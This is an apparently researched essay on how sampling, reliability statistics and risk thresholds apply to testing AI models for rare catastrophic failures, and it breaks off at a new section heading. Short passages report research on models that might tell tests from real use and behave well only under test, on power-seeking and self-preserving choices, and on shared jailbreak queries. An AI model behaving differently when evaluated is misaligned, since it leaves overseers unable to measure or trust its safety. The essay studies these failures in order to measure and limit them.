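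Under a zero-acceptance rule, an inspector rejects a lot if the sample contains even one defect, but a lot that passes may still contain defects. A lot of 100,000 items with 1,000 defective ones has a 55% chance of passing a zero-acceptance test of 59 items. An AI developer who announces "zero tolerance" for dangerous answers in testing may be describing a test that a dangerous model would usually pass.

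A failed test is more conclusive than a passed one, because one genuine defect proves that defects exist. But rejecting a lot over a single defect also means rejecting good lots. With a 59-item test, a buyer who considered a 1% defect rate acceptable would still reject 45% of lots at that rate. Chirico says that American purchasing moved during the Second World War towards plans that protected suppliers from this, partly because zero-acceptance plans seemed unfair to small firms. The case for protecting the supplier is weaker when an AI failure could be catastrophic, because the deaths that could follow from wrongly releasing a model are worse than the money lost by wrongly holding one back.

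The steps after a rejection are harder for an AI developer to copy. At a minimum, GD-OTS requires inspecting the entire lot for the characteristic that failed and correcting or removing every defective item. A developer can't inspect every answer a model might give and remove the bad ones. It can retrain the model or add a filter, but the altered system is in effect a new lot that needs new tests.

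Repeating the old test is not enough, because a developer may have fixed only the requests that failed. Drawing a fresh sample without fixing anything is also inadequate, because a lot with a 54% chance of passing the 15-item test has a 79% chance of passing at least once in two attempts.

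## What a clean test record shows about rare failures

When a developer repairs a model and finds no dangerous answers in a fresh sample of requests, the strength of that evidence depends on the size of the sample. An auditor can use the discovery sampling formula to rule out a failure rate of 1% or more, with 95% confidence, after 299 randomly chosen items with no failures. Catastrophic AI failures have to be far rarer than that, so developers need far more tests to show that the rate is low enough.

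### The rule of three

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so the sample size for 95% confidence is about 3/p. The rule of three reverses this relation. If n independent tests produce no failures, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99% confidence | Time for 95%, at one test a second |
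|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 8 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 35 days |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 460 million | 9.5 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 95 years |

Drug researchers use the rule of three when nobody in a trial has suffered a suspected side effect. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and regulators now require it. It gives an upper limit on the side effect's true rate, which people can easily mistake for an estimate. If a trial of 300 people finds no cases, the upper limit is one in 100, even if the true rate is one in a million.

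Suppose a developer runs 3,000 tests without a failure and then releases the model for a million similar uses. The rule puts the failure rate below one in 1,000, but at that rate a million uses would produce about 1,000 failures. The true number could be zero or in the hundreds. A model that fails 300 times in a million uses would pass all 3,000 tests 41% of the time.

Ruling out an unacceptable rate of catastrophic failure takes more tests than the deployment has uses. To keep the chance of any failure over a million uses to 1%, the failure rate must be no higher than about one in 100 million, and ruling out a higher rate takes 300 million clean tests. For a billion uses, it takes 300 billion.

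A model that only just met a limit of one failure in 100 million would usually fail a test that requires no failures in 300 million trials. It would fail three times on average, and would have only a 5% chance of no failures. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would need a failure rate about 58 times lower than the limit.

### Aircraft software and the limits of testing

Engineers faced this problem decades ago, when computers began to fly aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system that may fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. Such a system should run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before it fails. Waiting for a single failure would take 1.1 million years with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

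The requirement is less extreme than it sounds. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a similar limit for civil aircraft of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

Testers can't rule out rare failures by finding and fixing bugs, because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up first and those that cause rare ones remain. In data that Littlewood and Strigini cite from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to the failure rates of six programs as testers removed their bugs. If the trend for one program continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the 23rd alone would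 take about 340,000 years to appear. A repair can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one.

Another approach is to combine several separately written programs and follow the majority, but programmers tend to make similar mistakes, so the programs may fail together. If three programs each failed once in a million runs, and their failures were independent, the chance of two failing on the same run would be about three in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

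Testing can't establish how often two very reliable programs fail together. If they do so once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will most likely show no joint failure. An AI developer has the same difficulty checking an estimate of joint failure made by multiplying the failure rate of a model's refusals by that of a separate filter.

Littlewood and Strigini also asked how confident an observer should be after a program has run for a time t₀ without failing. For an observer with no prior knowledge of the program, they put the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing at:

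t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 50%. If we count tests instead of hours, 3,000 clean tests give a 0.3% chance of a million uses without a failure. A 99% chance would take 99 million clean tests, about a third of what the rule of three requires for a similar goal.

People usually know something about a system before they test it, and good reasons to expect a low failure rate can justify more confidence than testing alone would. But most of the confidence then comes from those reasons rather than from the tests. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer wants to claim that a program has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but will test it for only 1,000 hours. The observer must essentially believe the claim before the test begins.

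A developer might base such a belief on its record with earlier products. Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2) when a method has succeeded n times out of n and the observer knows nothing else about it. Ten safe models in a row would give the eleventh a 92% chance of being safe. Even this figure assumes that the new model resembles the old ones, which is doubtful if it is much more capable.

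Some complex products turn out to be extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year. The evidence came from operating very many copies. An AI developer can gather evidence the same way, but if the failure is a catastrophe, the public bears the risk while the evidence accumulates.

These arguments do not set one limit for every system. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, objected to readers attributing a fixed numerical limit to them. By then, faster and cheaper computers had made it feasible to simulate very long tests. They wrote that the main doubts in such tests are whether engineers can trust the test equipment and the procedure that decides which outputs are correct.

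Cheap computing also lets AI developers test many copies of a model at once. Butler and Finelli also allowed an exception for systems that act rarely and that testers can run much faster than in real life, and some AI agents fit this description. If an agent has 1,000 opportunities a year to delete a customer's data, a 1% annual risk of a wrongful deletion corresponds to one wrongful deletion per 100,000 opportunities. Ruling out a higher rate takes 300,000 clean tests, or three and a half days at one test a second, provided the simulated situations resemble the real ones.

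### Learning from near misses

A test that records only a pass or a fail discards information about how likely the model is to fail. A model may refuse two queries when a tester tries each once, even though it would give a dangerous answer to the first one time in ten and to the second one time in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, 2025) uses this difference to forecast failures that have not yet happened.

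Each query has an elicitation probability, which is the probability that one sampled answer to it shows the behaviour testers are looking for. Testers can estimate this by sampling many answers to the query. If the behaviour is producing one exact sentence, they can calculate the probability directly from the model.

Jones and colleagues then forecast three measures of risk for a deployment of n queries:

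- **Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries, which roughly represents the most effective attack.
- **Behaviour frequency** is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- **Aggregate risk** is the probability that at least one answer shows the behaviour if the model answers each query once.

Aggregate risk uses the formula for at least one failure, with a separate probability for each query:

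1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The measures can differ widely for the same model. If each of 90,000 queries has an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the worst-query risk is 0.001% and no query exceeds a 50% threshold, but the aggregate risk is 59%.

Much of the risk usually comes from a few queries with unusually high elicitation probabilities. A larger deployment will probably include worse queries than any in the test set, so the forecast has to extend beyond the data:

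1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every query in a test set, for example 1,000 queries.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). Higher probabilities get higher scores: one in a million becomes −2.63, and 1% becomes −1.53.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, note the share of the test set that scored at least as high, which is about one in 1,000 for the top query, two in 1,000 for the next, and so on.
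4. Fit a straight line through the ten points, with the logarithm of the share on one axis and the score on the other: ln(share) = aψ + b.
5. For a deployment of n queries, set the share to 1/n and solve for the score: ψ = −(ln n + b)/a.
6. Convert the score back to a probability: p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

Suppose, in an invented example, that the line gives a score of −2.0 at 1,000 queries and rises by 0.3 with each tenfold increase in queries. The worst query in 1,000 then has an elicitation probability of about 0.06%. The forecast is 1.7% for the worst query in 100,000 and 11% for the worst in 10 million. A developer who had seen only refusals in the first 1,000 queries would still have good reason to worry.

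The method assumes that the points stay close to a straight line far beyond the test set. Extreme value theory, the statistics of very high and very low values, gives some support for this assumption. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in large samples follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is nearly straight on this scale.

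The researchers tested the method mainly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which had not yet been trained as assistants. Another model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk for 10,000 to 90,000. They compared their forecasts with those of a simpler method, which fits a log-normal curve to all the test queries instead of a line to the top ten. The table converts their average errors from a logarithmic scale into factors.

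| Measure | Typical error, straight line | Typical error, log-normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 50-fold | 230-fold |
| Behaviour frequency | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Aggregate risk | 20-fold | 330-fold |

An estimate that is off by a factor of 50 can still be useful, because the probabilities range over many orders of magnitude and a pass-or-fail test might give no estimate at all. Forecasts of worst-query risk came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. That rose to 86% for forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the result for 90,000.

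The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal curve. Underestimates are the dangerous errors when a failure would be catastrophic, so a developer would need a wide safety margin even with the better method.

Most of these results concern the probability of one exact sentence, but a real answer could give the same information in many ways. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted every answer that contained a key term. The typical error in worst-query risk was only about 1.5-fold. They also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose power-seeking or self-preserving options under different instructions, and the average error in worst-query risk was 5 percentage points. That test used multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect how a model behaves when it can choose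 its own actions.

The largest deployments in these experiments were at most about 1,000 times the size of the test set. The same line could produce a forecast for a billion queries, but checking that forecast would take about a billion queries.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found that forecasts from the line were too low for all eleven models they tested. They used real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, the forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for another 2,050 prompts.

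The forecast can be too low when real use includes a rare kind of query that the test set lacks. If one query in 100,000 uses an unusual trick that works very well, a test set of 1,000 will probably contain none, and the ten highest scores will all come from ordinary queries. Jones and colleagues generated all the queries for each question from a single set of instructions, so their queries may have been more alike than those of real users. Their 34% is therefore a poor guide to how often the forecast would be too low in real use.

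Schwarzer and Niekum propose training a model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared error of the forecast on new queries by a factor of about 60. It also reduced the worst-case risk about as much as training directly against that risk. A version that changed the model less typically cut the squared error on toxic prompts by a factor of about three for one small model.

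### Sampling from a less safe version

Measuring a small elicitation probability normally takes many answers to the same query, because a single answer can easily miss a harmful response. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (April 2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues put 313 harmful questions to five small open models without trying to get past the safeguards. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the questions. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

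To avoid sampling so many answers, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, a standard way to estimate the probability of rare events. They first made a less safe version of each model by comparing its internal activity on harmful and harmless examples and adding the difference back while the model wrote. The altered model gives harmful answers much more often. For each harmful answer, the researchers then calculated how likely the original model was to write exactly the same text, and weighted the answer accordingly:

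weight = probability under the original model ÷ probability under the less safe model

The estimate is the total weight of the harmful answers divided by the number of answers sampled. If 400 of 1,000 answers from the less safe model are harmful, with an average weight of 0.00025, the estimate is 400 × 0.00025 ÷ 1,000, or one in 10,000. A sample of 1,000 answers from the original model would contain no harmful ones about 90% of the time.

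The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. But Angell and colleagues checked their results against 10,000 ordinary samples per question, which is too few to show whether estimates near one in a million are accurate.

The method also needs access to the model's internal workings, which outside testers often lack. If the less safe version rarely produces one kind of harmful answer that the original can give, a limited sample may miss it and make the estimate too low. The method causes failures on purpose, which is acceptable for text that nobody will use, but Schwarzer and Niekum point out that severe failures can be dangerous even during a test.

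Because these estimates took less computation, Angell and colleagues could study how much a question's wording affects the chance of a harmful answer. They had another model reword each of 309 questions 25 times, without trying to trick the model under test. One question asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, had about a one in a million chance of answering the original harmfully, but a 19% chance for the worst of the 25 rewordings. A developer who tested only the original wording would have greatly underestimated the risk.

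The researchers also used 30% of the reworded questions to predict the worst-case risk on the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This was a fairly easy test because they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every original question had rewordings in both groups.

Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate much smaller probabilities in an earlier study, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They looked at how often random inputs would make a particular word or word fragment a tiny model's top choice. To establish the true probabilities, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000, they ran about 4 billion inputs. They then tested how well each method could estimate those probabilities with only about 65,000 runs of the model.

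Importance sampling, which here meant searching for inputs likely to produce the output and correcting for the search, worked best. A second approach fitted a statistical distribution to the model's internal activity or output scores and extended it to rare cases. It did less well but still beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton think it is worth pursuing because it doesn't require anyone to find an input that causes the failure. If testers can't find one, importance sampling will probably give an estimate of zero, even though such inputs may exist.

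### When real use differs from the tests

The rule of three assumes that each real use has the same chance of failure as each test. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that engineers can't apply a reliability figure from one environment to another, and noted that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. An AI model's environment includes people who want it to fail.

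Suppose one query in 10 million gets past a model's safeguards. A test of 3 million random queries has a 74% chance of finding no failures. If it finds none, the developer can correctly say that the failure rate in ordinary use is probably below one in a million. But once someone finds a query that works and shares it, the failure rate among the people who copy it might be close to 100%.

Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who do not adapt to the model's responses, and they assumed that test queries and real queries come from the same source. Developers can instead search for failures themselves, but they may find one too rare to matter in practice, or search in the wrong place and miss a common one. The rule of three also doesn't apply to a clean result from a search, because the queries aren't a random sample. Such a result shows that the testers found no failure with the methods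 and time they had.

Ordinary use changes too. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past queries or a small trial release, but users may find new purposes for a model as its abilities grow. A developer might also connect a model to a company's payment system after testing it only as a chatbot. Three million conversations without a failure are very little evidence of how often the model would send money to the wrong account.

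A clean record also depends on how many failures the grader can recognise. When a trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical researchers to ask how thoroughly the trial looked for them. If a grader recognises only a share d of the failures, the ceiling on the failure rate rises from 3/n to 3/(nd). With 3,000 clean tests, the ceiling is one in 900 if the grader catches 90% of failures and one in 100 if it catches only 10%. If the grader can't recognise a certain kind of harm at all, no number of clean tests puts a ceiling on how often that harm occurs.

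People can't read 3 billion answers, so very large tests need automatic graders. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, it will produce 300,000 false alarms for people to check. Making it less sensitive would reduce the false alarms but let more real failures through. Angell and colleagues relied on AI graders. They acknowledge that these graders make mistakes and that a strong enough misaligned model could cause harm in ways that would go undetected.

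The most serious difficulty arises when a model can tell tests from real use. Wu and Hilton describe a possible model that looks for clues about whether it is in training or deployment and behaves well only in training. If such a model treats tests like training, its failure rate in tests can be zero whatever its rate in real use. Neither a billion clean tests nor a forecast from near misses would then help estimate the rate in real use.

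Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution of inputs broad enough to give a nonzero probability to anything the model might encounter in real use. Researchers could then estimate the probability of a catastrophic action across that distribution, even if they never observe one. They would need a very strict definition of catastrophe, so that the model could not meet it by accident. They would also need to estimate probabilities far too small to measure by ordinary sampling, in models much larger than the tiny ones Wu and Hilton tested.

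## Numerical limits on the risk of catastrophe

Someone has to decide how rare a failure must be to be acceptable, however much evidence the developer gathers. Auditors use materiality, a threshold expressed as an amount of money. For catastrophic failures, the most direct substitute is a maximum probability for a stated severity, such as a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that kills 1,000 people. This is a type of risk acceptance criterion, a rule set in advance for deciding whether a risk is low enough to accept. Aircraft makers and nuclear operators have worked with such limits for decades.

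### One in a billion per flight-hour

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American aircraft. Its guidance for manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), classifies system failures by the harm they would cause and gives each class an approximate maximum probability.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Average probability per flight-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 or less |
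| Major | Distress and possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion or less |

The lowest figure dates from the 1960s, when British regulators were working on Concorde. They estimated about one severe accident per million flight-hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions, such as losing all flight controls, and gave each an equal share of that rate, or one per billion flight-hours.

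The limit therefore applies to each failure condition, not to the whole aircraft. As mentioned earlier, a condition that only just meets the limit gives a fleet of 1,000 aircraft a 10% chance of a catastrophe over 30 years. With 100 such conditions, the fleet would have about ten catastrophic accidents on average over the same period. The FAA states that its figures are not goals for the accident rate. It has kept them because the aircraft designed with their help have been acceptably safe in service.

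Manufacturers must also follow a rule with no numerical limit. They have to assume that any single part will fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and design the aircraft so that the failure is not catastrophic. The FAA allows only narrow exceptions, such as a failure that is physically implausible. When it revised its rules in 2024, Airbus, Bombardier and Canada's regulator asked it to exclude single failures that a manufacturer had shown to be extremely improbable from a rule about how system failures affect an aircraft's structure. Boeing wanted to keep them in. The FAA refused to exclude them in *System Safety Assessments* (2024) because it had determined that doing so would reduce safety.

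Extra limits apply when two failures would be catastrophic together and one of them can go unnoticed for more than one flight. The chance that the hidden failure is present should be no more than one in 1,000. Once it is present, the chance of the other failure should be about one in 100,000 per flight-hour or less. Multiplying those two maximums gives one in 100 million per flight-hour, which is ten times too high, so a manufacturer has to keep at least one of the two chances below its maximum.

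Even a calculated probability below one in a billion is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The calculation is a check on a design that already tolerates single failures. An AI agent that can destroy a hospital's records and backups with one command would break the single-failure rule no matter how rarely it made that mistake. The delayed deletions and separate backups described earlier would fix this.

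### Risk to one person and risk to many

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) considers a yearly risk of death to a member of the public "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) takes these figures from ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014, last revised in 2020). ONR has since put a new edition out for consultation, so the figures may change.

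These numbers measure the danger to one person, whereas the aviation figure measures how often a type of accident happens. The difference matters greatly for AI because a model's harms could reach anyone in the world. If a regulator applied the one-in-a-million limit to each of 8 billion people, a model could meet it while having a one-in-1,000 chance per year of killing 8 million people chosen at random. Each person's annual risk would be 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

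Many regulators therefore add a limit on societal risk, the risk of one event that kills many people. The Dutch nuclear industry's limit is a yearly probability of one in 100,000 divided by N², for an accident that kills 10 × N people:

| Deaths in one accident | N | Maximum probability per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1 in 1 billion |

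Under the Dutch formula, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be 100 times less likely. Under a limit on expected deaths, it would have to be only ten times less likely, and a thousand deaths in one accident would count as no worse than a thousand separate deaths. The Dutch formula solves part of the problem with using expected totals for rare disasters, because a small probability no longer offsets a large harm one for one.

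Regulators agree less about societal risk than about individual risk. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the country and industry. An AI regulator looking to copy another industry's limit could choose from limits that differ by up to a factor of 100,000.

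### As low as reasonably practicable

Between the two British nuclear limits, regulators tolerate a risk only if the operator reduces it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a principle that goes back to the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. Above the upper limit, the operator must reduce the risk whatever the cost. Below the lower limit, it generally doesn't have to do anything more.

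The usual test under ALARP is whether the cost of a further safety measure would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, a plant has a one-in-100,000 chance per year of an accident that would kill 100 people, and a new valve would halve it. Over 40 years, the valve would save 0.02 lives on average. If each life counts as £2 million, the benefit is worth £40,000. A valve that cost £60,000 would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but under ALARP the operator would probably have to install it, because £60,000 is not grossly more than £40,000. The operator could decline a valve that cost £5 million.

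Auditors do something similar when they ask management to correct errors that are too small to be material. Under ALARP, an AI developer whose model's risk was already below the upper limit would still have to add a cheap filter if it made the model safer.

Critics say ALARP is vague and can encourage harmful risk aversion and discourage innovation. The vagueness would be a particular problem for AI, since the test requires an estimate of how much each measure reduces the risk. Nuclear engineers can often calculate how a valve affects risk, but it is much harder to estimate how many deaths a chatbot filter will prevent.

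### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, proposed a way for AI developers to use such limits. They call a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm a risk threshold. It addresses the thing people care about, but developers find a model's abilities much easier to measure than its risk. The researchers therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help decide where capability thresholds should go:

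1. Choose a risk threshold.
2. Build a risk model, which traces the routes from a model's abilities to the harm.
3. Find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the threshold.
4. Choose safeguards that would bring the risk back under it.

The earlier example of 20 groups trying to build a weapon, with a 2.0% chance that at least one succeeds without AI, can serve as a simple risk model. Suppose a regulator allows an AI model to add at most 0.5 percentage points to that chance. A model that raised each group's chance by a quarter, from 0.1% to 0.125%, would almost reach the limit, so the capability threshold should be set at or below that uplift. A model that doubled each group's chance would add 1.9 points and exceed the limit. But if safeguards kept 18 of the 20 groups from getting any help, it would add only about 0.2 points, and the developer could release it.

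The regulator in this example limits marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with a chosen baseline. Koessler and colleagues prefer limiting marginal risk for dangers that already exist without AI. They want the increase stated in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means many more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

The effect of a limit on marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose each new model adds 0.4 points of risk over the models already available. Every release meets the 0.5-point limit, but after ten releases the risk has risen by about four points. Auditors use performance materiality to keep small errors from adding up like this, and a limit on marginal risk needs something similar, such as a fixed baseline or a cap on the total from all developers. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold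 Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, describe comparisons with existing models as a slippery slope. They are especially concerned about models whose weights, the numbers that make them work, are free to download, because a developer cannot withdraw such a model after release.

A numerical limit also means little unless it specifies which dangers and what period it covers. American regulators used to limit the risk from a rocket launch to 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. In 2016 they replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is about the same total. To keep the total risk the same, an AI regulator who set a separate limit for each type of attack would need to make each one stricter as the list grew. A 12-month limit would suit a company's business year, but it could miss a weapons project that takes several years.

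### Thresholds with the number left blank

Raman and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, recommended thresholds for eight types of intolerable risk, including weapons, cyberattacks and large-scale discrimination. The thresholds mostly describe what a model can do. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model crosses the threshold if it is "substantially more useful" to an attacker than sources such as scientific papers and technical manuals. Their examples of thresholds with probabilities use letters in place of numbers, such as a "z% increase in the likelihood of loss-of-control scenarios".

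The paper makes up for some of the missing precision with a margin of safety, recommending that developers act when the increase in risk is substantial instead of waiting until it is severe. For a model with downloadable weights, it suggests a threshold about halfway to the ability of a human expert. It also recommends setting some thresholds without counting a model's safeguards, because users can often get around them.

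Raman and colleagues describe two ways to check whether uplift is below a threshold, using either the average estimate or the upper end of its confidence interval. The choice can reverse the result. If the threshold were a doubling of success on a typical task, the models in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial would pass on the average estimate (about 1.4 times) but fail on the upper end (2.62 times). The upper end is the safer choice when the harm could be catastrophic, and using it gives developers a reason to run larger trials, which narrow the interval.

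### Severity lines in law

Legislators have been more willing to put a number on severity than on probability. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, defines catastrophic risk by the size of the harm: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), the law requires developers to assess such risks and publish their assessments and planned protections. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks that address severe harms, such as AI-assisted bioweapon development, and to report critical safety incidents.

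Jackson and colleagues see these laws as part of a move towards "measurable risk thresholds". But California's definition identifies the disasters that a developer has to consider by their severity, without giving a frequency at which they would be tolerable. One model might have a one-in-100 chance per year of causing an incident that kills 60 people, and another a one-in-a-billion chance. Both incidents exceed the figure of 50 casualties, so a developer can't use that figure to decide whether to release either model.

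The definition also applies only to a "single incident." If a model contributed to 40 separate incidents that each killed ten people, none would meet the threshold, even though 400 people would have died. The definition suits catastrophic failures but, like any rule about the worst single event, leaves out harm that builds up across incidents.

A severity threshold can be useful even without a probability. It gives developers a common list of events to study and report on, and a regulator could add a frequency later. But it is not a complete limit on risk, because a developer could describe a 10% chance of such an incident accurately and in full and still not know from the threshold whether 10% is too high.

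### Outcomes that call for prohibition

Some people reject the idea of a tolerable frequency for the worst outcomes. Jackson and colleagues trace this view to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which rest on the claim that some risks must be prohibited, not just managed. The European Union's AI Act also bans certain uses of AI outright. Raman and colleagues call intolerable risks "absolute" and see no benefit that could justify them.

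This view is appealing because a regulator who announces an acceptable yearly probability of a man-made epidemic seems to permit one. Setting a number can also lead to bargaining, since a company that wants to release a profitable model can argue that one in 10,000 is nearly as good as one in 100,000.

A government can only prohibit things that people do. The weapons treaties ban conduct, such as making and stockpiling the weapons, and a country can comply by not doing it. No developer can guarantee that its model will never contribute to an epidemic, just as no airline can guarantee that it will never have a crash. A ban on any chance of that outcome would therefore ban the release of capable models. Some people would accept that, but they should argue for it openly as a ban on the models. Raman and colleagues do not propose such a ban. They use both likelihood and impact to identify intolerable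 levels of risk, and say that crossing some of their thresholds should lead to stronger risk management rather than an immediate halt.

Prohibition is more practical when it applies to a specific design or action. For example, aviation rules prohibit designs in which a single failure could be catastrophic, and manufacturers apply this prohibition together with the one-in-a-billion limit. A similar rule for AI might forbid giving an agent sole control over a dangerous laboratory process. An inspector could check compliance without estimating any probability, and a numerical limit could cover the remaining risk.

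### Whether the estimates can bear the weight

A numerical limit is only as useful as the risk estimates compared with it. Aircraft manufacturers can base their estimates on the failure rates of known components, but AI developers have almost no record of catastrophes to use. In the 20-group example, the estimate depends heavily on the number of groups, which nobody outside an intelligence agency is likely to know well. If there were 200 groups, the model that raised each group's chance by a quarter would add about four percentage points to the overall risk instead of 0.5. More thorough testing of the model would not reveal this mistake, because the tests don't measure how many groups there are.

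Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, describe several deeper problems. A typical risk model breaks an attack into steps and gives each a probability, and most current models treat the steps as independent. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 10% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the whole attack has a one-in-100,000 chance of success. But an AI system that is good at one step is probably good at the others, and if the steps always succeeded or failed together, the chance would be one in ten. Modelling how the steps depend on each other is laborious, because five steps have ten pairs and ten steps have 45.

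Researchers can study only some of the ways a disaster might happen, so many risk models in effect give a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound can help a developer compare two safeguards or show that an AI model exceeds a risk limit. But it cannot show that the model is within the limit, which the developer needs to know before releasing it.

Researchers also cannot check the results against past events, the way an insurer can compare a flood model with records of past floods. The catastrophes in these AI models have not happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. The workshop's participants suggested testing parts of a model separately, for example by comparing its assumptions about uplift with the results of controlled trials. They also suggested building several models with different assumptions. If the estimates differ, the differences at least show which assumptions matter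 most.

Given this uncertainty, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. A company that exceeds one might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more thorough tests. This is a sensible use of a rough estimate, but it is a much weaker rule than the one auditors follow. An auditor can't give a clean opinion on accounts that remain materially misstated, whereas a developer that exceeds the threshold could notify its board and still release the model.

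### Who chooses the number

Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to set the limit, because the public bears much of the risk while the company receives the profits. Raman and colleagues also oppose leaving the decision to industry, citing a survey in which 51% to 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set such thresholds. They add that the same damage to infrastructure might be affordable in a rich country and catastrophic in a poor one, which makes it difficult for any single government to choose a limit for a model used worldwide.

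A company that can't change the limit has a reason to produce a low estimate of the risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving separate assessors different steps of an attack, so that none can see how their answer affects the result. This makes manipulation harder, but whoever combines the answers is likely to treat the steps as independent unless each assessor is told to assume that the earlier steps have succeeded. Participants in the workshop wanted outside evaluators to check developers' risk models and did not want the same organisation to advise a developer and later audit it.

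Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments know more about terrorists and the weak points in a country's defences. Without both kinds of information, a regulator that set a limit on the risk of catastrophe could not tell whether anyone was meeting it.

Koessler and colleagues argue that companies accept some level of risk whenever they release a model, even if they never state a number. Suppose a developer declines to spend $10 million on a safeguard that would lower the chance of a disaster with 10,000 deaths by one in 100,000. The safeguard would save 0.1 lives on average, at a cost of $100 million per life. By declining, the developer acts as though that price is too high or the safeguard would do less than estimated.

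An outsider can't tell which of these the developer believes, and the developer may never have thought about the values or the estimates its decision implies. Writing down a limit before testing would separate the two, so that other people could object to the amount of risk the company accepts without having to dispute its measurements. It would also make it harder for the company to see an alarming result and then decide it was acceptable all along. The limit would not make the estimate more accurate, and a developer that reported a risk of exactly one in a million would be claiming far more knowledge than anyone has.

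## Setting failure rates for individual safeguards

Testing directly whether a system meets a limit of one catastrophe in 1,000 years would take too long. Auditors and safety engineers divide an overall limit into smaller ones that they can check. An AI developer could do the same for the filters, monitoring and other safeguards meant to keep a dangerous request from leading to a catastrophe.

### Dividing up a limit

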